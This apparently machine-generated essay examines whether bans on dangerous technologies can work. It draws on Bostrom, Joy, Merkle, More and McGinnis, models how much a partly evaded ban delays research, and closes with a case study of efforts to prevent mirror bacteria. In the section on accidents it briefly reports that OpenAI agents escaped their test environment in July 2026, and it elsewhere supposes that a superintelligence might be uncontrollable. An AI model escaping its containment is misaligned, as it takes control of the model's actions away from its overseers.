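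Ordinary policing relies largely on deterrence. Most people obey the law because they might go to prison, and society survives the crimes of those who don't. Deterrence fails against a person who doesn't mind being caught, and if one crime can destroy a city, society has to prevent it rather than punish it afterwards. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion.

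Persuading half of the willing attackers to change their minds would reduce the risk only slightly. Suppose the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could be anything from 1 to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers makes a difference only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one. A factor of two covers about 0.3 of a tenfold range, and there are four such ranges, so the chance of this is 0.3/4, or about 7.5 per cent. Bostrom estimates that it would reduce the risk by 5 or 10 per cent.

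He therefore considers how a state could stop every attempt in advance, and describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a human officer watches the recording and can question the wearer or send the police or a drone. People can take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own. Software blurs intimate parts of the body, and other officials watch the officers for abuses.

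Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of global economic output. For 8 billion people, that would be about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is an assumption, not an estimate of what such a system would cost now. He adds that the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

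Accuracy could be a bigger problem than money. If 8,000 people would attempt an attack and one success would be a catastrophe, the authorities would have to stop all of them. To have a 90 per cent chance of that, they could have no more than about a 1 in 76,000 chance of missing each attacker, assuming the misses were independent. The system would also accuse innocent people. Bostrom suggests that after the loss of a few cities the public might accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners, so the system could wrongly condemn no more than 1 person in 10,000.

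### Bostrom's warnings and his critics

Bostrom does not recommend building the Panopticon, and says that his paper leaves out most of the arguments against it. He warns that despots could use such a system to prevent rebellion, that an intolerant majority could impose its views on everyone, and that people who knew they were being recorded might stop saying anything unconventional. Even a system left switched off would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could switch it on. He suggests requiring permission from several independent bodies before anyone can use the data, but is unsure whether this would work in practice.

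Surveillance at home also does nothing to stop a government from breaking a ban. Bostrom thinks that some dangers would require strong global governance as well, so that no country could refuse to police its citizens. He acknowledges that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, people might never get the chance to try an alternative. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that totalitarian states had been unstable partly because their subjects could see freer and richer countries abroad, and that a totalitarian world government would remove that comparison. Bostrom responds to such fears by arguing that a careful system introduced in calm times might prevent a much harsher one introduced in a panic after an attack.

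The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that Bostrom treats invention too much like drawing balls at random from an urn. He proposes that researchers map possible technologies and identify the dangerous ones in advance, so that governments could steer research away from them. Bostrom partly agrees. He rejects giving up technology in general but supports avoiding particularly dangerous lines of research and developing protective technologies first. However, a map would also show attackers which technologies to pursue.

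Ćirković also argues that totalitarianism creates some of the people who want to destroy civilisation. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards kill her father. A novel is weak evidence for this, and at least one such group, Aum Shinrikyo, grew up in democratic Japan. If halving the number of would-be attackers reduces the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, as in Bostrom's arithmetic, doubling it should not raise the risk by much more. The effect would matter most while few people had the necessary skills.

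### A few facilities or every capable person

Governments need very different powers depending on how many people are able to break the ban.

| Who could break the ban | Powers the authorities need |
|---|---|
| Owners of a few very large facilities | Inspectors on site, sales records, satellite pictures |
| Trained people in thousands of laboratories | Licences, background checks, screening of orders, surprise visits |
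| Almost anyone with ordinary equipment | Constant surveillance of private life |

Kurzweil's objection does not apply to large facilities. Germany and Japan have let IAEA inspectors into their nuclear plants for decades and have remained democracies. If inspectors could enter AI data centres, the companies that own them would lose some secrecy and profit, but the authorities would not need to watch anyone at home.

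Policing thousands of laboratories would intrude more on scientists. Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in some laboratories. He would also have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anybody buy a DNA-making machine. Democracies already use some of these powers. Since 2002, Americans who work with certain pathogens have had to pass an FBI check. Such measures are compatible with a free society, but they cannot stop every violation. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, killing five people, though some experts doubted the evidence.

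The objection that a ban would require policing everyone applies once almost anyone could do the forbidden work. No democracy could watch every home and computer closely enough to guarantee that nobody broke the ban and still remain free in any ordinary sense. Less intrusive monitoring would not be enough if a single violation would be catastrophic.

A technology can move from one group to another. Advanced AI would move if better methods greatly reduced the number of chips it needed, and assemblers might move once anyone who obtained one could copy it.

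The best argument for Joy's proposal to limit knowledge as well as devices is that a ban could slow the research that makes a dangerous technology cheaper and easier to develop. That could keep the number of possible violators small enough for ordinary inspectors to manage. But governments would have to act early, while the danger was still hypothetical and a ban was hardest to justify.

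## Whether a ban that some evade is better than none

A free society could not police a ban so closely that nobody broke it. Ralph Merkle, the nanotechnologist who designed the broadcast architecture, said in an interview quoted by the Foresight Institute that relinquishment "is not effective at all" unless it is completely effective. If 99.99 per cent of people obeyed, he argued, the other 0.01 per cent would be the ones to develop the technology.

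In his essay for the Extropy Institute, More thought a partial ban would be worse than none. He called it unilateral disarmament, because responsible people would give up powerful technologies and leave them to "those full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition." He was willing to give up inherently dangerous designs where safer ones existed, but he expected less careful developers to refuse even that. He concluded that open societies had to develop the technologies faster, because only the most advanced knowledge would let them defend themselves.

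Kurzweil added that research driven underground would continue without ethics or regulation. Hughes worried that countries obeying a ban would lose the research they needed to protect themselves against both weapons and natural epidemics such as SARS and avian flu.

Arguments that a ban some evade is worse than none assume that evaders can finish the work after most of the field has stopped, and that they are more dangerous than the people who gave it up. They also assume that law-abiding countries could have built effective defences if the research had continued. Each assumption is true only in some cases.

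### What evaders lose when everyone else stops

Merkle did not explain how so few people would complete the technology. Suppose 100,000 people worldwide could contribute to building a molecular assembler. If 99.99 per cent of them obey the ban, ten are left to build it. A government that broke the ban could employ thousands, but then the ban would not be 99.99 per cent effective.

Evaders also depend on people who obey the law. Investors will not fund a product that nobody can legally sell. Specialists can find safer jobs, suppliers may refuse an order or report it, and other scientists stop publishing results that the evaders could use. Scher expects criminal penalties and social stigma to cut the world's frontier AI research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. He calls this figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the authorities will enforce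 the law.

A ban cannot withdraw results that scientists have already published. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, imagines that one laboratory has just built an assembler and that all but the last few stages of the research are public. Other laboratories could soon build their own, and a ban that began at that point would deprive them only of those last stages.

### How long a leaky ban might delay the work

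Suppose a project needs *T* more years at the field's present level of effort. If a ban cuts effort to a fraction *f* of that level, and the speed of progress is proportional to effort raised to the power *k*, the project will instead need *T*/*f*^*k* more years.

If *k* is 1, a tenth of the effort produces a tenth of the speed. The true value of *k* is probably lower, because researchers in a large field duplicate one another's work and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. If *k* is 0.5, a tenth of the effort still produces about a third of the speed. The table shows how long a project with five years left would take.

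| Effort that continues | *k* = 1 | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 years | 16 years | 10 years |
| 1% | 500 years | 50 years | 20 years |
| 0.01% | 50,000 years | 500 years | 79 years |

The first two rows cover Scher's range, and the last row uses Merkle's 0.01 per cent. Even with the lowest *k*, Merkle's evaders would need most of a lifetime. There is no agreed value of *k* for any of these fields, and Scher was estimating the effect of one draft agreement on AI, so the figures are illustrations rather than forecasts.

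The formula also treats the evaders as a single team. If ten secret groups each had 1 per cent of the original effort and could not share results, each would need 50 years at *k* = 0.5, whereas one group with the whole 10 per cent would need 16. A great power that cheated with a third of the world's original effort would finish in less than nine years.

The delay shrinks further if the work becomes easier. A secret laboratory can buy cheaper instruments and read about discoveries in fields that remain legal. If these improvements double the speed of the work every *d* years, the project takes *d* × log₂(1 + 0.69*T*/(*d* × *f*^*k*)) years.

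If the speed doubles every five years, the 50-year project in the table's first row takes only 15 years, and the 16-year project takes about eight. Without a ban, the work would take a little under four years, so the ban adds about 11 years to the first project and between four and five to the second. If the speed doubles every year, the 50-year project takes about five years, only three more than without a ban.

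A narrow ban lets most research continue, so governments give up less than they would under a wide ban, but some of that research helps the evaders. AI systems that can do research could also make *f* much larger than would be expected from the number of people involved.

### Accidents and deliberate attacks

Merkle assumed that "the most responsible parties" would be the ones to stop. Whether a ban would then be harmful depends on what could go wrong.

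A ban can reduce the risk of an accident even if the most careless group ignores it. Suppose a hundred careful laboratories each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of accidentally causing a catastrophe in a given year, and one careless group has a 1 in 100 chance. Together they have about a 10 per cent chance of causing at least one that year. If a ban closes only the careful laboratories, the chance falls to 1 per cent.

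This result could be reversed if a ban drives work underground, as Kurzweil argues. A secret laboratory cannot easily ask outside experts to check its safety precautions, and its owners have a reason to conceal accidents, as Soviet officials did after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. But in this example, secrecy would have to raise the group's yearly risk from 1 per cent to more than 10 per cent before the ban did more harm than good.

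More's objection is much stronger against a ban meant to stop terrorists than against one meant to prevent accidents. Careful laboratories would not release a plague on purpose, so closing them removes no attackers, though it may keep their discoveries from people who would misuse them. It also stops the work of scientists who might have developed a treatment.

Even a responsible developer might lose control of a superintelligence. OpenAI employs safety researchers, yet its agents escaped from their test environment in July 2026. If nobody can control a superintelligence, a ban that stops only the more careful companies still removes a danger.

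### Would defences have worked?

Joy thought that defences would arrive too late and would themselves be dangerous. In support, he quoted the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke on the American plan of the 1980s to shield the country from nuclear missiles. Clarke thought local defences that let through only a few per cent of the missiles might be possible at vast expense, but he called a national shield "nonsense." He suspected that a total defence might be possible in a century or so, but that the same technology would produce weapons far worse than missiles.

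A defence that stops 97 per cent of attacks is valuable against ordinary weapons, but if the weapon copies itself, the remaining 3 per cent may be enough to cause the whole catastrophe. Joy's critics were therefore relying on defences to be nearly perfect, the same standard they demanded of a ban.

Kurzweil's best example of a successful defence was the response to computer viruses, which also copy themselves. He estimated that they had done damage equal to much less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit of computers and networks, though people had feared they would destroy the networks. He expected a far more intense effort against replicators that could kill.

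The comparison makes defence look easier than it is. A programmer can sometimes write a fix within hours and send it to millions of machines, and the owner of a ruined computer can restore its files from a copy. Medical defences take longer to develop. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and Western regulators authorised the first vaccines that December. That was extraordinarily fast for a vaccine, but governments had recorded about 1.8 million deaths by the end of the year. An average level of damage, like Kurzweil's 0.1 per cent, is also a poor guide when a single failure could be catastrophic.

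The vaccines saved millions of lives, so More and Hughes were right about the value of research that can be used for defence. But the mRNA vaccines came from decades of ordinary biomedical research, which a ban on making viruses deadlier would not have stopped.

Some defensive research is harder to exempt. To test whether a vaccine works against a more dangerous strain, a scientist may first have to make the strain. If the ban permits this, a weapons programme can use vaccine research as a cover, but if the ban forbids it, nobody will know whether the vaccine works until someone uses the strain in an attack.

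### The Soviet programme as a test

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the closest thing to a real test of More's argument, because one great power gave up a class of weapons while its main rival secretly kept building them. The Soviet programme achieved a great deal. Hughes writes that its scientists applied genetic engineering to smallpox and explored combinations of anthrax, smallpox, plague and Ebola strains. The defector Ken Alibek said that the country kept tonnes of smallpox virus and could produce anthrax on a similar scale. Another defector, Sergei Popov, described bacteria his team had altered to make an infected animal's immune system attack its own nerves.

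These scientists could draw on the work of the wider field. American researchers had developed the basic method of genetic engineering in 1973 and published it openly, and biology remained legal everywhere. Biopreparat also had a superpower's funding. In the delay model, its *f* was large and progress in permitted research kept helping it. The Soviet case therefore supports Merkle's claim about a government that evades a narrow ban, but it provides little evidence about a small private group such as Aum Shinrikyo, whose biological weapons failed.

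The Soviet programme added much less to the country's power than to its stock of weapons. There is no good public evidence that its most ambitious engineered organisms became usable weapons, and nobody has shown that the Soviet Union used biological weapons in a war after it signed the treaty. The Soviet Union also could not openly threaten anyone with weapons it claimed not to have. The United States had kept its nuclear arsenal, so it had not disarmed in the sense More feared.

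Protection from Soviet anthrax required vaccines, drugs and detectors, which the convention allowed the United States to develop. An American stock of anthrax would not have protected anyone. Hughes credits the country's later growth in biomedical research with enabling it to respond to an attack, and he cites Project Bioshield, a biodefence programme that Congress approved in 2004. Both came while the United States belonged to the convention. Hughes's example supports his objection to banning all of biology, but it counts against the claim that a narrow ban leaves a country defenceless.

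The case doesn't prove that evasion is harmless. If the Soviet Union had released a contagious weapon during a war, the Americans might not have had enough vaccine. But an American weapons programme might have made matters worse, because Soviet spies or other governments could have copied its discoveries.

### McGinnis's case for advancing safer AI

In *Accelerating AI*, the legal scholar John McGinnis (2010) raised the objection against Joy's proposal as it applied to AI. He argued that nobody could regulate AI research "without empowering the worst nations on earth", because military power depends on computing, and that hostile countries would have more reason to develop AI if the United States gave it up. He thought a treaty would be harder to verify than nuclear disarmament, since there were many routes to powerful AI and researchers could follow them in a garage. The largest AI systems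 now need huge data centres, so the point about garages no longer applies to them.

McGinnis wanted the US government to fund research on "friendly AI", meaning AI that would not use its independence to endanger people. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would award grants to projects that advanced AI and included safeguards, much as the National Institutes of Health do for medical research. The programme would start small and grow if it worked. If friendly systems stayed ahead in computing power, they could help find ways to prevent dangers from other AI.

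He thought this was possible because AI need not want power. Evolution favoured animals that put their own welfare first, but AI would not necessarily be a product of evolution. He thought the more likely danger was that AI would be indifferent to human welfare, which programmers could fix fairly easily by making it weigh human values. He conceded that a will to power might still emerge and that his plan could fail.

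The plan depends on friendly AI staying ahead, but a developer that skips safety work saves time. Government grants might offset that advantage. A more serious problem is that nobody may be able to tell whether the leading system is friendly. McGinnis favoured grants over a prize partly because the government had no clear definition of the finished product. Without a reliable test, the government could spend years helping the wrong system get ahead.

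McGinnis took the idea of friendly AI from the Singularity Institute, which also considered relinquishment infeasible. The institute later became MIRI, which concluded that safety research was unlikely to succeed in time, changed its position and drafted the agreement to halt work on superintelligence. Such a halt would give safety researchers more time. It would be compatible with McGinnis's grants if the research they funded did not itself make AI much more powerful.

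### Differential technological development

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom argued that it was probably impossible to prevent the development of any feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that governments and others could still influence how fast technologies arrived and in what order. He proposed a policy of differential technological development, in which they would try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones.

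In biology, for example, governments would pay for vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective equipment and sensors, and delay work on weapons. In nanotechnology, they would try to have defences in place before many countries or groups could build dangerous replicators. Bostrom's later paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, also favours technologies that reduce the risk of natural catastrophes.

A ban can be part of this policy even if some evade it. Bostrom observed that an imperfect ban may be enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but that a single breach could be fatal with replicators that can spread in nature. Even then, a ban has some value if it delays a breach or makes one less likely. In his example of the newly built assembler, he wanted countries to restrict its use, under thorough monitoring, until they had defences. He supported using force as a last resort against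 a country that refused.

Differential technological development depends on judging which technologies are protective, and people disagree. In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence early because it could advise governments and shorten the dangerous period between the first nanotechnological weapons and adequate defences against them. MIRI thinks superintelligence should be delayed. Both positions are consistent with the policy, which gives no way to choose between them.

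### When a leaky ban helps

Suppose a dangerous technology is five years away and a good defence against it is 12 years away. Suppose also that a ban reduces work on the dangerous technology to 10 per cent, and that *k* is 0.5 for both. The result depends on whether the ban also stops work on the defence.

| Policy | Dangerous technology arrives | Defence arrives |
|---|---|---|
| No ban | 5 years | 12 years |
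| Ban that spares defensive research | 16 years | 12 years |
| Ban that also cuts defensive research to 10% | 16 years | 38 years |

Without a ban, people are undefended for seven years. A ban that spares defensive research gives them a defence four years before they need it. Hughes and More would be right to oppose a ban that also stops most defensive research, because it leaves people undefended for 22 years against evaders who may be the only ones with the technology.

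More's alternative was to accelerate the research. In this example, four times as much effort would produce the defence in six years, which is still a year too late. If the same research also advanced the dangerous technology, that would arrive sooner too. His policy works when defence is easier than attack or can advance separately. If Joy was right that no adequate defence is possible, exempting defensive research from a ban achieves nothing, and the ban can only delay the dangerous technology.

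Merkle's conclusion holds when little work remains. If a project is six months from completion, the same ban delays it by only about a year. His conclusion also nearly holds when the evader is a great power that already has most of the people and equipment it needs, because the ban hardly reduces its effort. It doesn't hold for a small group that is trying to build an assembler and still has most of the science to do.

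The only defence against a superintelligence may be another superintelligence, as McGinnis's plan implies. In that case, a government that obeys the ban gives up the defence along with the danger, and More's word "disarmament" is accurate. But if nobody can control a superintelligence, building a second one adds to the danger.

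## The attempt to prevent mirror life

A ban delays a dangerous technology most when much of the research is still to be done, as it is for mirror life. Since December 2024 a group of biologists has been trying to stop anyone from creating a mirror organism, without restricting the rest of genetics. Their campaign is a recent test of the fine-grained relinquishment that Kurzweil favoured.

### How a mirror bacterium would differ from ordinary life

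Many molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids, and its DNA and RNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms of all these molecules. Evolution could not produce one, because it changes organisms in small steps and all of these molecules would have to switch at once.

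Living things recognise molecules largely by shape, so they often cannot deal with a mirror version. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* gives the example of left-handed glucose, which people can taste but cannot digest. Drug companies use mirror molecules to make drugs work for longer, because the body is slow to break them down and its immune system largely ignores them. More than 20 approved medicines include at least one right-handed amino acid.

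The same property could be deadly in something that multiplies. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) describes how a mirror bacterium might cause an infection. Bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system destroys them. To help do this, the immune system cuts up their proteins and displays the pieces to specialised cells, which help start antibody production. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the cutting and did not reliably trigger antibodies. A mirror bacterium might therefore multiply inside people, animals and plants without being specially adapted to them.

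Outside the body, viruses called phages kill a large share of ordinary bacteria, but they could not infect mirror bacteria. The Nobel laureate Jack Szostak, a co-author of the paper, calls this "absolutely 100 percent sure" in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025). Many microbes that eat bacteria might also be unable to digest mirror ones. Mirror bacteria would have less to eat than their rivals, since many nutrients have the wrong handedness. However, some common bacteria, including *E. coli*, can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, and a photosynthetic mirror microbe would not need to find food.

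Adamala and colleagues doubt that any defence would be sufficient. Doctors might treat some patients with mirror antibiotics, but nobody could treat every forest and ocean. Two of the co-authors, George Church and Farren Isaacs, developed a safeguard that makes bacteria depend on an artificial nutrient. The group concluded that even this would not make mirror bacteria safe enough to create, because the bacteria might evolve to live without the nutrient and another scientist could remove the safeguard fairly easily.

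### Why nobody has built one

A mirror cell requires "both the ingredients and the recipe", as Sebastian Oehm, another co-author, put it in BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (2026). The ingredients are mirror versions of everything a cell needs. The recipe is a method for assembling a living cell from non-living parts. Biologists have not yet managed this even with ordinary molecules, but they are getting closer. In 2026 a team at the University of Minnesota reported a non-mirror synthetic cell, nicknamed SpudCell, that copied its own genome, grew and divided for a few generations.

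The hardest part to make may be the ribosome, which builds a cell's proteins. It consists of more than 50 proteins folded together with long strands of RNA. In 2022 Ting Zhu, a Chinese molecular biologist, and a colleague reported making mirror copies of the RNA, but nobody has made a working mirror ribosome. A mirror genome is also a long way off. Chemists can make mirror strands a few thousand units long, whereas the smallest genome known to sustain a laboratory-grown cell has about 531,000 units.

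Adamala and colleagues mention another possible route, which is to engineer a natural bacterium to make mirror molecules and then convert it step by step. Most estimates of the time needed range from 10 to 30 years. Experts at a British government meeting in January 2025 thought it would take "at least decades", according to the Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025). *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) suggests that a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion might succeed sooner.

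### The scientists who changed their minds

Scientists warned in 1992 that mirror organisms would be immune to attack from normal life, but funders later saw them as an attractive challenge. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to choose exciting, high-risk ideas for the US National Science Foundation to support, and mirror bacteria became a leading candidate (Ornes, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*). The foundation awarded a grant that year to "design, construct and safely deploy" mirror cells. The grant was worth $4 million according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), or $3 million according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. Chinese and European public funders supported related work.

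In December 2024, the biochemist Kate Adamala and 37 colleagues, working in nine countries including China and the United States, published a warning about mirror life in *Science*. Several of them, including Adamala and the biochemist Michael Kay, had hoped to create mirror life themselves. The paper and a 299-page technical report argued that nobody should create a mirror organism unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

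In *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a biologist who abandoned the work recalls concentrating on one part of the problem without the training to judge the ecological or medical consequences. The biologist joined the early discussions of the danger only because of a sideline in biosafety. The biologist writes that the case shows science can regulate itself, but also that those involved were lucky to notice the danger in time. That luck matters more for a future ban, since the next team to pursue a dangerous idea may not include a safety specialist.

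### What funders and governments have done

In February 2025, scientists met at Asilomar in California, 50 years after a famous meeting there on genetic engineering. They signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research showed convincingly that it posed no severe risk. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety reviewed the 2024 analysis and supported its main findings. Participants at meetings at the Institut Pasteur in Paris and then in Manchester discussed what to restrict. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium.

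WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life*, published on 5 February 2026, found few foreseeable benefits in mirror organisms beyond satisfying curiosity and ambition. *Mirror Life*, a brief issued on 9 March by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called for a global forum to define red lines. The National University of Singapore co-hosted another international meeting on 28 and 29 September.

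None of these bodies can forbid research. Funders have more influence because biologists need their money. Several American funders have said they will not pay for attempts to create mirror life, while UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public funder, has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. The strongest measure so far came in July 2026. According to The Straits Times, the United States classified the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that gives an organism harmful new abilities, and barred federal funding for it.

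The American rule binds scientists who take federal money and has little effect on privately funded research. It does not make the work a crime, and a later administration can usually reverse such a policy without Congress. No treaty bans mirror life as such. The Biological Weapons Convention covers biological agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it forbids a mirror bacterium made as a weapon but would permit one made to manufacture drugs. Some researchers have proposed using the convention to ban mirror cells outright. That would require agreement from members who have argued about verification since the 1990s.

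By February 2026, the major scientific bodies had not declared even a voluntary moratorium. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Ireland that he was disappointed, because a promise not to do research aimed directly at mirror life seemed "a simple ask".

### RAND's case for restraint without waiting for others

The American research institute RAND published *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* on 31 July 2026. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue that governments must act before the first mirror organism exists, because there may be few warning signs and containment may be impossible afterwards. They want the United States to begin by engaging China and to share risk assessments openly, since an alliance that excluded rivals might provoke the competition it was meant to prevent.

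They also want the United States to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects that another country is doing so. A second mirror bacterium would not protect anyone from the first. If developing one gains nothing and adds another chance of an accident, a government does at least as well by abstaining, whatever its rival does, and it doesn't need to trust the rival. The same promise would be reckless for most weapons. In the game between two governments, a government that expected its rival to develop the technology did better by developing it too.

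The result depends on every government seeing the payoffs this way. Kalra and colleagues warn that some might reject the evidence of danger or imagine they could control a mirror organism used as a weapon. For instance, a government with a stockpile of mirror antibiotics might think its population safe and overlook the danger to its crops.

### Scientists who dispute the danger

David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, thinks the evidence that mirror bacteria could evade immune systems is weak. He told BBC Science Focus that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He argues that several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness and that chemists could make mirror versions of others fairly easily. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, thinks mirror bacteria would be at "a gross competitive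 disadvantage" in nature, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

The experts at the British meeting, who included two of the 38 authors, agreed that some current antibiotics would work against an infection. They also said mismatched molecules might prevent a mirror bacterium from harming its host in some of the usual ways, such as invading cells. But they said nobody knows how far this would offset its ability to hide from the immune system, and they thought even a small amount of growth inside the body could be harmful.

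Computer simulations by Fady and a colleague suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, but simulations are weaker evidence than laboratory tests. His think tank is therefore offering grants for experiments on antibiotics and immune responses that use mirror molecules without making anything close to a living cell. These experiments could settle some of Perrin's objections, but they could not show how a mirror bacterium would spread in the wild, which nobody can test safely.

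Despite the uncertainty, even a modest chance of catastrophe is enough to justify banning mirror bacteria if they offer few benefits. Critics have a better argument against restricting the research that leads towards them, because its benefits are larger. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, who welcomed the American rules on DNA screening, called bans on research and funding premature in a comment quoted in Wikipedia's *Mirror-image life*. The article also quotes two executives of companies developing mirror-molecule drugs, who thought the concerns exaggerated or early restrictions unwise. They have a financial interest in the matter, but so does Oehm, who co-founded a company that explores mirror proteins and still supports limits.

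### Where to draw the line

Adamala and colleagues would ban attempts to create mirror bacteria and prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They would not restrict individual mirror molecules or most research on synthetic cells. They also suggest monitoring purchases of the units and short strands that could be used to make a mirror genome, much as DNA suppliers screen ordinary orders.

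A limit on strand length would be easier to enforce than a rule about a scientist's intentions, because an inspector could measure a strand without asking what it was for. Aptamers, short strands that bind to a target in the body, are usually fewer than 100 units long, thousands of times shorter than the smallest working genome. But a determined buyer could order many short pieces and join them, so the rule would have to cover sets of genes as well as single strands. It would also restrict the use of long mirror DNA to store data, which is attractive because the DNA is durable.

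The mirror ribosome is the most disputed case. Chemists now build mirror proteins by joining small pieces, a slow method for large proteins. A mirror ribosome could make these proteins from mirror RNA in a test tube, outside any cell, which would help companies that want to use them as drugs. It would also supply the hardest part of a mirror bacterium to build. Zhu, now at Westlake University in China, is working on one, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Weigh the Risks of Mirror Life*. In his *Nature* commentary, Zhu (2025) notes that scientists disagree about whether to impose moratoria and what they should cover, and calls for careful study of the facts. Fady would prefer that nobody make a mirror ribosome but could accept one that never went into a cell.

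Oehm warns against drawing the line just before the final bad outcome, because crossing it even slightly would then put the world at risk. A RAND scientist, also writing in *Issues in Science and Technology*, wants the line drawn early enough to stop people who would ignore the rules. The scientist argues that such people cannot yet do the expensive groundwork, so legitimate laboratories should not do it for them, even if that means losing some useful science. This is the strongest reason to include ribosomes in the ban, but also the one most likely to reduce support for it, because working scientists would have to give up a tool they want.

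### The recombinant DNA pause of 1974 and 1975

Biologists had stopped their own research once before. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, but held back when colleagues objected. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: adding new antibiotic resistance or toxin genes to bacteria, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in a cell.

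Berg later wrote that scientists everywhere observed the pause. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar and agreed to lift it for most experiments. They matched precautions to the estimated danger, using sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside them, and continued to rule out a few of the riskiest experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into rules for the research it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as the work proved safer than many had feared.

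Commercial interest grew quickly after the pause. Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, opened in 1976, and American patients could buy insulin made by engineered bacteria by the early 1980s. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, that was racing to be the first to copy the rat insulin gene committed a minor violation by using a piece of carrier DNA that the institutes had not yet certified. The researchers said they destroyed the results and began again.

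Unlike the mirror-life pioneers, the scientists of 1974 gave up experiments they could already do. But most of the signatories expected to resume, and they waited only about seven months, whereas the campaign against mirror life asks for an indefinite halt. Asilomar is therefore a good precedent for a short pause while experts assess a risk, but it offers little support for a permanent ban.

### Why restraint was possible

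Cuéllar and colleagues argue that mirror life should be easier to control than nuclear weapons because nobody has made it and its benefits are small. It probably also helped that few laboratories were near the frontier and that leading researchers were willing to argue against their own project. The table compares mirror life with three whole fields.

| Condition | Mirror life | Genetics | Nanotechnology | AI |
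|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the danger | Broad, with some dissent | Only for certain experiments | Little | Deeply divided |
| Low commercial value | Probably | No | No | No |
| Low military value | Probably | No | No | No |
| Few capable laboratories | Yes | No | No, except perhaps for assemblers | Yes, for the largest models |
| Pioneers willing to stop | Several have | For months, in 1974 | They wrote safety rules instead | Many want a joint slowdown |

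Mirror life meets nearly all of the conditions at once, so this case alone cannot show which mattered most. The history of recombinant DNA suggests that a technology's usefulness matters. In 1974 that field also had few laboratories, and its pioneers were willing to pause, but the research was enormously useful, and safety rules replaced the pause. Heritable genome editing, where start-ups see a market, has also been harder to restrain than mirror life.

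Mirror bacteria may have more commercial value than the table suggests. Adamala and colleagues and the WHO expect that chemists will be able to make enough mirror molecules without living cells. But the British experts reported that synthetic chemistry cannot yet produce some of the most promising ones at scale, and called this a key motive for developing mirror organisms. If a valuable drug could be made only by mirror bacteria, one of the main conditions supporting the ban would disappear. Public research into safer ways of making these molecules might therefore help the ban as much as another declaration would.

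### Two years of restraint before the capability exists

No research group is known to be trying to create a mirror organism now, although Kalra and colleagues report that some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell. The pioneers made real sacrifices, including funded projects and ambitions they had held for years. But nobody could have finished a mirror bacterium between 2024 and 2026, so the absence of one is almost no evidence about whether the restraint will last.

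An observer in 2024 might have seen an even chance that the restraint was durable. If even fragile restraint had a 95 per cent chance of lasting two years, because the work was still too hard, then two years without a breach should raise the observer's confidence that it was durable from 50 per cent to only about 51. Twenty years without a breach after mirror bacteria became practical would be much stronger evidence. If fragile restraint had only a 10 per cent chance of lasting that long, the observer's confidence would rise from 50 per cent to about 91.

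Creating mirror life is becoming easier. Other scientists are developing synthetic cells and mirror enzymes for good reasons, and the UN advisers expect further progress to lower the cost and widen the range of people who might try. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* quotes Church as saying that a "sufficiently mischievous" person could already start from published work. In the same article, John Glass, another of the 38 authors, imagines a different kind of violator, a future drug company that announces it will build mirror life, promises to keep it contained, and asks the public to trust it.
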